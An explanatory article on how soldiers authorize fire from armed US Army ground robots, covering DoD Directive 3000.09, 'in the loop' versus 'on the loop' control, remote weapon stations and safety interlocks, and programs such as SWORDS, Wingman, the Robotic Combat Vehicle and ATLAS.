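# Human authorization of lethal fire on armed US Army ground robots

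## What does it mean for a soldier to authorize a robot's fire?

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed wheeled or tracked vehicle that carries a weapon and the cameras to aim it. Soldiers drive it and fire its weapon remotely, usually from a crewed control vehicle that stays further back and connects to the robot by radio. The US Army has built and tested such robots with machine guns, cannon and anti-tank missiles, and its officials have said throughout that a soldier decides when the robots fire.

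The soldier who authorizes a robot's fire usually does not see the target directly. At a 2023 panel that Mobility Engineering Technology covered in *AUSA 2023*, Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, then director of the Army team for next-generation combat vehicles, listed the four components of such a system: a chassis, a network, a control vehicle with its interfaces, and modular payloads for the robot. The soldiers in the control vehicle would work "several terrain features away, beyond line of sight". They would get most of their information about a target from the robot's sensors over a radio link, and would send the command to fire over the same link.

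Much of the Army's experience with these machines comes from its Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a January 2019 plan for three sizes: an expendable light robot of up to 10 tons, a medium one of 10 to 20 tons, and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons with weapons able to defeat any known enemy armored vehicle. Soldiers began with surrogates because the robots did not exist yet. According to an Army research director's remarks to reporters in Warrior Maven's *Army robot vehicles call for fires in test attack targets*, the early surrogates were four refurbished M113 personnel carriers, controlled from two gutted Bradley fighting vehicles. In January 2020 the Army chose QinetiQ North America to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. In September 2023 it signed agreements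 worth about $24.72 million with McQ, Textron Systems, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense for two light prototypes each, according to John (2023) in *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*. The Army planned to equip a first unit in fiscal year 2028, but it halted development in May 2025, after Textron's Ripsaw 3 had reportedly won the competition. An Army source quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* objected to choosing a single vendor and paying "almost $3 million per copy".

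The Army remained interested in ground robots after the RCV program ended. In August 2025 it asked industry for commercial robotic vehicles at no more than $650,000 each, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) described a wider turn toward such machines by November 2026, though many American models remain more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. But no RCV reached an operational unit, so all that is known about soldiers authorizing an RCV's fire comes from prototypes and trials.

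Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials commonly describe the soldier's role as "human in the loop", an informal phrase that does not appear in the directive.

### The steps of an engagement

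Army crews learn to shoot as a sequence of tasks. According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, the training circular *Direct Fire Kill Chain* standardizes that sequence for every direct-fire weapon in the armored, Stryker and infantry brigades, partly to keep soldiers from hitting their own side or bystanders. *How Will You Take the Shot?*, an undated essay on marksmanship, lists the five steps soldiers memorize: detect, identify, decide, engage, assess. A trained shooter can complete them in less than three seconds.

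For a robot, two of the five are too coarse. "Decide" covers both choosing a target and permitting fire on it. "Engage" covers both pointing the gun and pulling the trigger. In a rifleman these happen in one head and one pair of hands, so nobody needs to separate them, but software can take over one half and leave the other to a person. If we split both steps and add the possibility of calling the whole thing off, we get eight:

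1. Detect: notice that something is there.
2. Identify: work out what it is, a tank or a tractor, and whose.
3. Select: pick this object, out of everything in view, as the one to attack.
4. Authorize: give permission to fire on it.
5. Aim: turn the gun, measure the range, allow for movement.
6. Fire: release the shot.
7. Assess: look at the effect and judge whether a second shot is needed.
8. Stop: cease fire, or break off before the first round, because something has changed.

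A machine can do much of this while a person still decides. It can detect and identify targets, and *Targeting at Machine Speed*, an analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, lists target recognition among the things AI does best. The analysis also describes uses for AI in estimating battle damage. Software can calculate the aim, and motors can point the weapon. Under the directive, a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator and choose the moment of firing without counting as fully autonomous, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. A robot can also break off an attack by itself without reducing the soldier's authority, as long as the soldier can stop the attack too.

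When a soldier studies the picture, picks out a vehicle and presses the trigger, the soldier has selected the target, and pressing the trigger both authorizes and fires the shot. Software can separate these steps. If it times the shot, there is a gap between permission and firing, during which a second vehicle may drive into view or someone may climb out of the targeted vehicle with their hands up. If software proposes the target and the soldier presses "yes", the soldier has clearly authorized the shot. Whether the soldier also selected the target is harder to say, and depends on how much of the scene the soldier saw and had time to consider.

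### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a robot is watching a road, and its camera picks up a vehicle at a tree line.

With a soldier *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon can fire. The robot sends back an image, perhaps with a box drawn by software around a vehicle. A soldier looks, concludes that it is an enemy armored vehicle, and gives the command to fire. If the soldier is unsure or busy with another screen, the robot does not fire.

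When a soldier is *on the loop*, the weapon can engage without approval, but the soldier watches and can stop it. The software classifies the vehicle, turns the gun and begins the engagement. The soldier has perhaps a few seconds to call it off, and the robot will fire if the soldier is too unsure or busy to do so.

When the soldier is *out of the loop*, someone sends the robot to that road and switches it on, and the robot then finds and attacks the vehicle with no one able to intervene.

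The soldier's screen could look identical in the first two cases. But if the soldier does nothing, a robot with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, places the three cases on a scale along which the machine gains freedom of action and people lose direct control.

On-the-loop weapons already exist. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, often have an automatic mode for attacks too large and fast for people to handle. In this mode, the operator in effect tells the computer to choose its own targets and fire, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003, according to the same article. These systems are weak evidence of how on-the-loop fire would work in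 ground combat, and probably make it look better than it would be. An incoming missile looks like little else in the sky, whereas a vehicle under trees might be a tank, a farmer's truck or part of a friendly patrol.

The labels are also less precise than they first seem. The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Primer* (2026), applies "in the loop" to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, including "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their own after launch. So a person can be in the loop without steering the weapon to the end. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the image suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. This criticism has some force for ground robots, because an engagement has eight steps and "in the loop" does not specify how much of the work before approval the soldier did. A soldier who examines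 a vehicle for a minute and one who taps to approve the twentieth box of the hour are both in the loop. The phrase is still worth keeping because it does establish one thing, that the robot cannot fire without approval.

Officials also use the phrase "human in the loop" as a promise. An Army researcher named Osteen said in the U.S. Army's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots* that the United States will keep a human in the loop however capable robots become. Horowitz (2025), who presented the 2023 directive to reporters as the responsible Pentagon official, objects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people in and around the Pentagon keep citing a policy requirement that does not exist. A soldier's approval of each engagement is therefore better understood as the Army's practice in building and using its robots than as a requirement of the directive.

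### Driving and firing

The word "autonomous" causes much confusion because in Army announcements it often refers to driving. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting as separate functions, and a robot can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

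The Army's Wingman project is the clearest case of a vehicle that drives itself but leaves the decision to fire to soldiers. Engineers equipped a Humvee to drive itself and hit targets with its 7.62 mm weapon. They insisted that soldiers, not computers, would decide when to pull the trigger, according to the U.S. Army's *Wingman program developing armed robotic vehicles to be controlled by soldiers*. Such a vehicle might choose its own route to the tree line, steer around ditches and park behind a rise without anyone at the controls, but it could not fire until a soldier told it to. A Patriot launcher in automatic mode does the reverse, staying where its crew parked it while the computer picks what to shoot at.

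Recent purchases have gone toward autonomous driving. In August 2025 the Army awarded about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI to put self-driving systems on infantry vehicles, as John (2025) reported in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*. We can't infer from such a contract who would fire a weapon if the Army later mounted one. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, however independently they drive.

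Driving off-road has turned out to be hard. The RCV's operators were to steer it remotely or give it tasks to carry out semi-autonomously, but after a software assessment in June 2024, an official quoted by the Congressional Research Service admitted that industry was "nowhere near where people think" on off-road autonomy. The Army later gave up its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, as its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). The article also describes the Army's new plan, which divides the work by mission, including "autonomous reconnaissance" and "autonomous strike". "Autonomous strike" could mean a vehicle that drives itself to a firing position and waits for a soldier, or one that picks its own targets.

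The two kinds of autonomy still affect each other because a soldier's attention is limited. Lacdan (2024) reported in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* that a platoon in a July 2024 exercise ran four robots from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third. Some Army robots still took two soldiers each. The Army wants one soldier to control many robots, and better self-driving is one way to achieve that. But a soldier with five robots at five tree lines has less time to assess each vehicle that appears on the screen. Soldiers could then approve fire with less careful judgment, even if the rule about firing did not change.

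### Two questions

Most of the dispute about these weapons is over who selects the target and what happens when the person who is supposed to decide cannot be reached.

Target selection matters more than the trigger because the directive uses it to make its main distinction between kinds of weapon, and because it can shift gradually from soldier to software. This can happen even if the soldier still has to approve fire, when the software determines which objects the soldier sees and the soldier has little time or reason to look for others.

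The second question arises because the soldier and the gun are in different places. Hills block radio signals and enemies jam them, and the directive lists both jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. If a robot with a soldier in the loop loses its link, it cannot receive approval to begin a new engagement. This protects the farmer at the tree line but can expose an infantry platoon that was counting on the robot to cover its flank. A robot with a soldier on the loop can still fire after losing its link, but the soldier can no longer stop it. Unless its designers made it hold fire when the link drops, it has become an out-of-the-loop weapon without anyone deciding that it should. The Congressional Research Service presents the ability to operate where communications are poor or absent as the main military attraction of weapons that choose their own targets,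 so effective enemy jamming gives the Army a reason to let robots select targets.

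## How does a soldier fire the weapon on an Army robotic combat vehicle?

The soldier sits in the control vehicle and watches the view from the robot's gun sight on a screen. With a hand controller, the soldier turns the gun until the aiming mark is on the target, arms the weapon and pulls a trigger. A radio sends these commands to the robot, where electronics fire the gun. Army officials and manufacturers have publicly described the RCV prototypes' weapons, control vehicles and radio link. The switches and safety circuits in between are harder to document, so much of what follows about them is inferred from similar weapons on crewed vehicles, Pentagon safety guidance, and patents of the company that supplied the RCV's fire controls.

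### The remote weapon station

A *remote weapon station* is a motorized gun mount on the outside of a vehicle. A gunner operates it from a seat inside, behind armor. The Army's standard model is the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, or CROWS. Kongsberg, the Norwegian manufacturer, reports in its product sheet *PROTECTOR CROWS* that American forces have received more than 17,000 stations. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the main parts: a cradle for the gun, motors that swing and tilt it, a device that cocks the gun remotely, an ammunition feed, a laser rangefinder, day and night sights, a joystick, and a display with the fire controls.

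On a crewed vehicle, cables connect the joystick to a gun a meter or two above the gunner's head. To arm a robot, engineers can keep the joystick and the gun and replace the cables with a radio. Army slides from 2012, published by the defense industry association NDIA, show a "wireless extension kit" that linked a CROWS control grip to a weapon station on a Ripsaw. This Ripsaw predates Textron's RCV prototype of the same name.

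In July 2020 the Army chose Kongsberg to supply wireless fire control for the light and medium RCVs, according to Tressel's *Kongsberg Defense to provide wireless fire control for RCV* (2020). A year earlier the company had fired a 12.7 mm machine gun and a Javelin anti-tank missile from a CROWS on an uncrewed vehicle in Alabama, sending video and fire commands by radio. The light RCV was to carry the CROWS-J, a version with a Javelin launcher. The medium RCV could carry either the CROWS-J or a turret with the 30 mm XM813 cannon, according to Overt Defense's *Kongsberg Win Wireless Fire Control Contract for US Army Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2020).

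Kongsberg said in C4ISRNET's *Anti-tank robot tanklets and the future of lethal autonomy* that a weapon on a robot should work the same way as one on a crewed vehicle, and that the operator carries out the whole engagement from one set of controls. This is the best reason to think that what we know about CROWS also applies to the RCV.

### From the screen to the gun

The soldier decides whether to fire by looking at a narrow camera picture. In late 2009 the Army compared military police who had CROWS, a remotely operated weapon station, with others whose gunners stood behind armor plates on the roof. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, concluded that CROWS was more accurate at long range on the move. But its crews struggled to notice people close to the vehicle and took longer to work out where enemy fire was coming from, because they lacked the sights and sounds available to an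 exposed gunner. The thermal sight covers only 10 degrees, which is about 87 meters across at a distance of 500 meters but only 3.5 meters across at 20 meters. At that shorter distance, a gunner studying a man with a rifle could miss a child two meters to his left. The CROWS gunners sat in the vehicle that carried the gun, while an RCV gunner might be two kilometers away, although all-round cameras on the later robots made up for some of the lost awareness.

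The video also reaches the soldier late. Robert Testa, technical lead for remote weapons at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal, said in Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots* that his team was aiming for a delay of at most 250 milliseconds, about when people begin to notice one. In that time, a gun that fires ten rounds a second fires two or three, and a truck crossing the view at 36 kilometers an hour moves two and a half meters. If someone steps in front of the target, the soldier sees it a quarter of a second late, and the command to stop firing takes more time to reach the gun. Testa said armed drones can tolerate longer delays because they launch a single guided missile, while a ground robot shoots "dumb bullets". The 250 milliseconds was a goal for remote weapons in general, not a measurement from an RCV.

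Software does some of the aiming. A CROWS can measure the range with its laser, calculate how far ahead of a moving target to aim, and keep the sight on a target the gunner has chosen.

The soldier then arms the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that firing require at least two messages, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a separate action. The robot should check that they arrive in the right order. Every weapon should have its own identifier and respond only to commands that contain it, so that a command for one robot cannot fire another's weapon. Crews should load and power the weapon as late as possible. A program may depart from these recommendations if it documents its reasons. The guide assigns the arming and firing actions to a "control entity", which may be a human or software,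 so it does not require a person to take them.

*M2/M3 Bradley Fighting Vehicle*, an Army course text, describes a palm switch on the commander's control handle that powers the turret and arms the trigger, so pulling the trigger without squeezing the switch should do nothing. The RCV's controls probably had something similar, because Kongsberg wanted to keep them familiar, but that is a guess. Smythe (2021), in *DEVCOM Engineers test RCV-M at Fort Dix*, mentions touchscreens and physical controls for the medium prototype but doesn't describe the trigger.

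Other safeguards, called interlocks, block a shot even after the soldier has armed the weapon and pulled the trigger. A Bradley's triggers stop working when the gun points at part of the vehicle. CROWS crews can program no-fire zones, and DOT&E noted that the Army's revised 2012 course taught them how. NDIA slides on installing CROWS also list sensors on hatches and doors, presumably to keep the gun from hurting someone climbing out. A robot has no crew aboard, but soldiers may walk beside it, and a no-fire zone fixed to the hull does not move with them.

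The last safeguard is an emergency stop. A Kongsberg patent application, *Method and system for operating a safety-critical device via a non-secure network* (2023), describes one for a weapon station on a robotic vehicle. A switch at the soldier's position sends two signals through separate circuits. When the switch is on, the first signal is high and the second is low, and turning it off reverses them. The weapon works only with the high-low combination. If a circuit fails or the radio link drops, the two signals become equal and the weapon shuts off. A light is green when the weapon is enabled, red when it is disabled, and dark when there is a fault. Signals sent back by the robot control the light, so a soldier who has switched the weapon off can see whether the robot received the command.

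We don't know whether the RCV prototypes had this particular switch, but its design illustrates a general principle that permission to fire should require a continuous signal, and the absence of a signal should count as a refusal. We discuss later the harder question of whether a whole vehicle should stop when its link fails.

### Arming and firing over separate channels

In everything described so far, the soldier both arms the weapon and pulls the trigger. A design that Kongsberg patented in 2024 leaves the soldier the first of these and gives the second to software on the robot. Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace's *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* uses RCVs as its example, though a patent is not evidence that anyone installed the design in an Army vehicle. The gun fires only if three signals are present at the robot's fire control computer:

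- an enable signal, which the patent labels PALM, with which the soldier hands the weapon over to the software;
- an arming signal, ARM, with which the soldier approves an engagement and picks the gun or the missile;
- a trigger signal, TRIG, which the software generates.

Before a mission to watch a tree line, for example, a soldier loads rules for the area, such as what the robot's software should report and when it may fire. The soldier then sends the enable signal, and the software starts scanning with neural networks that report any object detected above a set confidence threshold. When the software has locked on to a vehicle, it sends the soldier still images, the type of threat and a map showing the vehicle, the robot and friendly forces. The soldier reviews these and, if satisfied, arms the weapon through a hardware circuit separate from the software's own channel.

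After the soldier approves the target, the software checks three things before it fires: whether it kept its lock on the vehicle the whole time, whether the approval came soon enough, and whether all systems stayed stable. While it waits, it also requires a higher confidence to keep tracking the vehicle than it needed to report it. These checks are meant to keep the robot from shooting a different vehicle from the one the soldier approved. If the checks pass, the software makes its last corrections for ballistics, notifies the soldier and sends the trigger signal. Afterwards it transmits information about the damage, and the soldier can withdraw the arming signal.

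The soldier is in the loop because the gun cannot fire without approval for the specific engagement. But of the eight steps in an engagement, the software now detects, identifies, aims and fires, and it also proposes the target. The soldier authorizes fire, judges the damage and can stop the attack.

The separate channels protect well against a gun firing without permission. Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace argues that an unintended shot would require three independent units to fail within the same short period if the error is in the soldier's control station, or two if it is in the robot's own targeting computer. But the channels don't help if the soldier approves the wrong target. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, and the soldier glances at a blurred still and agrees, all three signals will be present and correct, and the gun will fire at the tractor.

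The system is designed to use still images because live video needs a fast radio with a short range, while arming signals and a few images fit on a slower one that reaches farther. According to the patent, fast radios do not cover enough ground, so the robot has to do more by itself. Still images let the soldier control the weapon from a greater distance but provide less information for deciding whether to fire.

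It is unclear whether Kongsberg's design follows the Pentagon's safety guide, which recommends, of the arm and fire commands, that "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system). If this means that at least one command must come from outside the robot, the design complies, because the soldier sends the arming signal. If it means that neither may come from the robot, the design does not comply, because the robot sends the trigger signal. The guide also rules out AI control of the circuits that set off a weapon. In Kongsberg's design, the software that sends the trigger signal also uses neural networks, though Kongsberg could reply that the networks only find targets and that a conventional fire control computer makes the final decision.

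### SWORDS in Iraq

The Army's first armed ground robots in a war zone, called SWORDS, relied very little on software. The manufacturer Foster-Miller and Picatinny Arsenal developed SWORDS from a small robot already common in Iraq and Afghanistan. It ran on tracks, weighed about 200 pounds and carried an M249 light machine gun. One soldier used a portable control unit to drive the robot, aim and fire, from up to 800 meters away if nothing blocked the view. The early version did not show the gunner the distance to the target.

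*Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) describes the robot's controls under the heading "Gunner in the Loop". Picatinny had asked for several safety changes. The soldier had to follow a set sequence to arm and then fire the weapon, and received a warning when communications got worse. A kill switch could power the robot down. The engineers disabled firing on the move because the mount was not stabilized. The two-step sequence in the 2021 guide was therefore already in use on a robot fifteen years earlier. Officials were already stressing in 2005 that SWORDS was not an autonomous killer robot, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

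Three SWORDS robots went to Iraq in 2007. That August, *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) noted that there were no reports of their use in combat. The Army did not let them patrol. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that senior leaders had safety concerns and that the robots ended up in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked why the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the three had never moved from those positions and that the 80 more robots the Army had wanted were never built.

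Accounts of what went wrong differ. Kevin Fahey, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programs, said that the turret had moved without a command. Magnuson's later article describes a chassis that moved by itself during a demonstration for senior officers. Foster-Miller counted three uncommanded movements, which Gizmodo attributed to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide down a hill. Fahey said that the gun had never fired on its own, so the controls over firing seem to have worked, but the Army lost confidence anyway. That was reasonable, because a soldier's authority over the trigger is worth much less if the barrel may swing toward friendly troops while the weapon is armed.

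### Wingman

Wingman, the armed Humvee that drove itself, automated more of the steps before firing. Engineers began the work in 2014. *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics* (Udvare, 2018) describes a second Humvee with a crew of five: a driver and a vehicle commander in front, and behind them one soldier who operated the robot's weapon, another who operated the robot vehicle, and a gunner in the roof hatch. The gunner had a long-range scope and could send a target's coordinates to the robot. The weapon operator therefore was not always the first to pick out a target, and had to rely on a colleague's judgment as well as on the screen.

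A targeting system from the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory detected possible targets in the video, and the user chose which one to engage. The system also tracked the target to compensate for the delay in the radio link. Otherwise, a gunner has to follow a moving vehicle with a joystick while watching out-of-date video. With tracking, the gunner marks the vehicle once, and computers on the robot can do much of the aiming by making small corrections. This makes the soldier's shots more accurate, but the soldier still selects the target and controls the trigger.

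Udvare wrote that the prototype complied with the directive, then in its 2012 edition. As the program's deputy chief, Udvare also told the US Army that "for the foreseeable future, you will always have a Soldier in the loop". This was partly because Udvare thought it would be decades before autonomous systems were smart enough to operate alone, and saw the soldier as a way to make up for the systems' poor perception.

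The early experiments had only limited success. The team wanted Wingman to qualify on the Army's gunnery course for crewed vehicles, which has ten engagements against 16 targets and a pass mark of 700 points out of 1,000. The course would have been a fair test of whether a remote gunner can hit targets, but it would have tested authorization only weakly because the targets are silhouettes on a range and nobody has to judge whether one is a civilian.

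### The surrogates and the 2021 prototypes

Soldiers used the M113 surrogates to try the arrangement as a unit. Fox News reported that in an early test the four robots called for artillery, and attacked directly only when people told them to. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division then spent about a month with the robots at Fort Carson in the summer of 2020. Lacdan (2020) reported in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* that each of the two converted Bradleys held six soldiers, and each robot had all-round cameras and a 7.62 mm machine gun. The soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 meters away, though the range was shorter in dense forest. Target-recognition software was planned for the next phase.

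Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's work on next-generation combat vehicles, said "We don't want the machine deciding" and "the humans are in charge". He also wanted "very specific rules" about what the machine would and would not do. He was describing the intent for the whole program, including driving, and did not specify how much software might do before a soldier decides.

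Purpose-built robots followed in 2021. Roque reports in *Live-fire testing with US Army robotic combat vehicles begins* that crews in a converted Bradley at Camp Grayling, Michigan, remotely fired a machine gun, a grenade launcher and a Javelin from the light prototype. A soldier can stop a machine gun between bursts, but the Javelin is a fire-and-forget missile, so any mistake in authorizing the shot has to be caught before launch.

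The medium prototype fired its XM813 cannon and M240 machine gun for the first time on June 30, 2021, at Fort Dix in New Jersey, with the gunners again operating it from a converted Bradley. Smythe reported that the gunners were employees of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, not soldiers, and that a government engineer was in charge of the range. The engineers used high-speed cameras to study how the cannon shook the turret, measured how widely the shots scattered, and checked that messages arrived at both ends. The test is good evidence that a person in one vehicle could fire a 30 mm cannon on another, but it did not examine how a tired crew under attack would decide whether to fire. The Army meant to explore that question with soldiers at Fort Hood the following year.

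Two weeks later Kongsberg connected guns on two crewed vehicles and two robots in one network at the Army's Maneuver Center. Army Recognition called it the first demonstration in which several uncrewed vehicles engaged several targets at the same time. The company had developed a related system for the Marine Corps in which one gunner can control several weapons and several gunners can take turns with one. In the emergency stop application, a weapon accepts commands from only one control panel at a time, so two soldiers cannot give the same gun contradictory orders, but the design does not limit how many guns one soldier can oversee.

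### How many soldiers per gun

In 2020, soldiers ran four robots from two Bradley control vehicles, which carried twelve soldiers in total. Each robot had a crew of two, which left two soldiers in each Bradley to operate the vehicle itself. Sergeant Scott Conklin, one of the robot operators, told Lacdan that two people could handle the workload, but that the frantic pace of working with the all-round cameras made the robots challenging to operate.

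Lacdan reported that the July 2024 exercise showed the cavalry unit needed a third control vehicle, so the unit reorganized and took three to the National Training Center in September. It needed the third vehicle partly because the platoon had to communicate on several radio networks. Nobody said that gunners had missed targets or approved bad shots, so the change is only indirect evidence about firing. Still, a soldier answering the company commander on the radio is not studying the gun sight, and spreading the same robots over more control vehicles should give gunners more time to look.

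The Army's long-term aim is for one soldier to control many robots, in the air as well as on the ground, which would leave a gunner less time to watch each gun. If one gunner had to watch four guns equally, the gunner could watch each one for 15 seconds per minute.

### On the loop for driving, in the loop for firing

From SWORDS to the 2021 prototypes, a person fired the weapon. Driving was the part of the job that moved toward on-the-loop control. Wingman could follow waypoints, and the crew stations for the RCV prototypes let soldiers either set waypoints or steer remotely. The clearest descriptions of on-the-loop firing for such a robot are theoretical.

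Testa said that the Army's engineers could "easily enable" existing weapon stations to aim and engage targets autonomously. But Testa objected that the sensors and processors of the time gave little or no assurance about what the gun would be shooting at, and that doctrine required people to supervise the aim, the choice of target and the trigger pull. The technical objection weakens as target recognition improves.

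Pentagon safety guidance recommends that a weapon fire only with human consent, or else with the consent of a control entity, which can be software, under criteria that the operator has set or verified beforehand. Kongsberg's patent describes a version of this among its five levels of operation, which range from plain remote control to "Pre-Authorized" engagement. At the fourth level, the soldier approves a particular target. At the fifth, the soldier might approve a class of objects within a set area, and the robot then finds and attacks them while the soldier supervises.

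The patent classes the fourth level as in the loop and the fifth as on the loop. The older emergency stop application, from the same company, classes both levels as on or off the loop, so the company does not use the labels consistently. The application also describes a robot that would work with a person in the loop while the fast radio is available, and on or off the loop when only the slow one gets through.

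Outside the RCV program, Kongsberg and the Dahlgren laboratory agreed in September 2021 to demonstrate "autonomous target identification, recognition and engagement" on weapon stations for the Navy and Marine Corps, Defense Daily reported. Kongsberg said that it was building on its RCV work. Seapower (2021) identified the laboratory's software as the Automated Remote Engagement System, or ARES, an abbreviation also used for the targeting system on Wingman. It is unclear from the word "engagement" whether a person would approve each shot in the demonstrations.

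Kongsberg meant its three-signal design to serve both the fourth and the fifth level, and the soldier's screen, arming switch and radio would be the same for both. The levels seem to differ in the firing rules loaded before the mission, and in whether the soldier arms the weapon against one vehicle or against every vehicle of that kind that comes down the road.

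## How much of the decision is left to the soldier when software finds the targets?

When software finds the targets, the soldier can still refuse any of them but mostly chooses from a list the software has drawn up. The Army calls this software *aided target recognition*. It finds and labels possible targets in sensor images and shows them to a soldier. The value of the soldier's approval depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the soldier can notice its mistakes.

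### From image to approval

A camera sweeps the area, and the software looks for patterns resembling the vehicles and people in its training images. It scores each candidate and counts any score above a set threshold as a detection. With a lower threshold, the software finds more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that detects mines in sonar images, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note that designers usually accept extra false alarms to miss fewer targets.

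The software then classifies the object as a person or a vehicle, a truck or a tank, or perhaps a particular model of tank. These labels describe what the object looks like, not whether it is hostile. Don Reago, who directed the Army's night vision laboratory, said in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) that the software might report a human who appears to be carrying a weapon, and that the soldier would have to decide whether that human was an enemy.

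The software may then rank the objects by threat, and it cues the soldier by drawing a box on the video or adding a small picture to a list. The soldier then accepts or refuses, and accepting both completes the selection and authorizes fire.

By refusing targets, the soldier can correct the software's false alarms but not its misses. If the software misses an enemy vehicle, it gives no cue, and the soldier has to find the vehicle unaided. Misses are most likely where the scene differs from the training images. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, an Army Research Laboratory briefing, Tweedell (2022) warns that target recognition can fail when an adversary changes appearance or tactics.

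### ATLAS

The Army's best-known project of this kind is ATLAS, which stood for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System when the Army asked industry for ideas in February 2019. The notice called for "autonomous target acquisition technology", according to Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program*. It also set a goal for ground vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process". Inside Defense reported this goal that week, and Rohrlich (2019) then brought it to a wider public in Quartz.

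Quartz wrote in its headline that the Army wanted to turn tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that acquiring, identifying and engaging targets was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy. The Army had meant something narrower. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) explains that soldiers use "engage" for anything from destroying a target to talking with a village elder, and "lethality" for any improvement to a weapon, including a better sight. The head of the Pentagon's AI center had seen the problem within hours of the notice going online and tried to prevent a "firestorm".

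The Army then added a paragraph to the notice. In it, reproduced in Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, the Army places the program under Directive 3000.09, denies any change of policy, and promises to evaluate all uses of AI against the department's legal and ethical standards. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) described only new wording and talking points, although its headline suggested that the program itself would change. The Army left the original sentences unchanged, as Gizmodo noted, so the speed goal stayed. Neither the new paragraph nor the directive it cites guarantees that a person will approve each shot.

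Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer at Picatinny Arsenal, told Breaking Defense that a soldier would have to press a palm switch before the gun could fire, and that without it the firing pin would never reach the weapon. Russell replied that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. The switch kept the 2019 design from firing by itself, but a later version could use a motor in place of the soldier's hand.

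Reporters saw the system at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland on October 28, 2020. By then the Army had replaced "Automated" in the name with "Aided". The prototype was an uncrewed turret with a 50 mm cannon on a tracked chassis. For safety, the crew sat behind it in an M113 connected to it by cables. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020), an infrared sensor on the turret rotated constantly. When the software detected a possible threat, a still picture of it appeared in a column on the left of a touchscreen. When the operator touched a picture, the gun turned to center its sight on the object, and the system recommended ammunition and a type of fire. The operator could then approve and pull the trigger, adjust the settings, or break off the engagement.

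A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried the targeting software on dummies and a pick-up truck. The Army had disabled the firing button. The system selected a burst of shells that explode in the air for infantry and a single armor-piercing round for a vehicle. It listed targets but did not show which to shoot first, because ranking was still a planned upgrade. The Army hoped that help from the software would let one person do the work of both commander and gunner, freeing people to operate robots remotely.

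An Army video by Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, presents the speed goal as a capability, with crews engaging three targets in the time they now need for one. Officials at the demonstration would not say how much faster the system was. Much of the time could be saved on steps that involve little judgment, such as searching, swinging the turret, measuring the range and choosing ammunition. But suppose a manual engagement takes 12 seconds, including four that the gunner spends studying the target. Cutting the total to four seconds without shortening that look would require every other step to take no time. If the machine still needs two seconds, the gunner loses half of the time for judgment.

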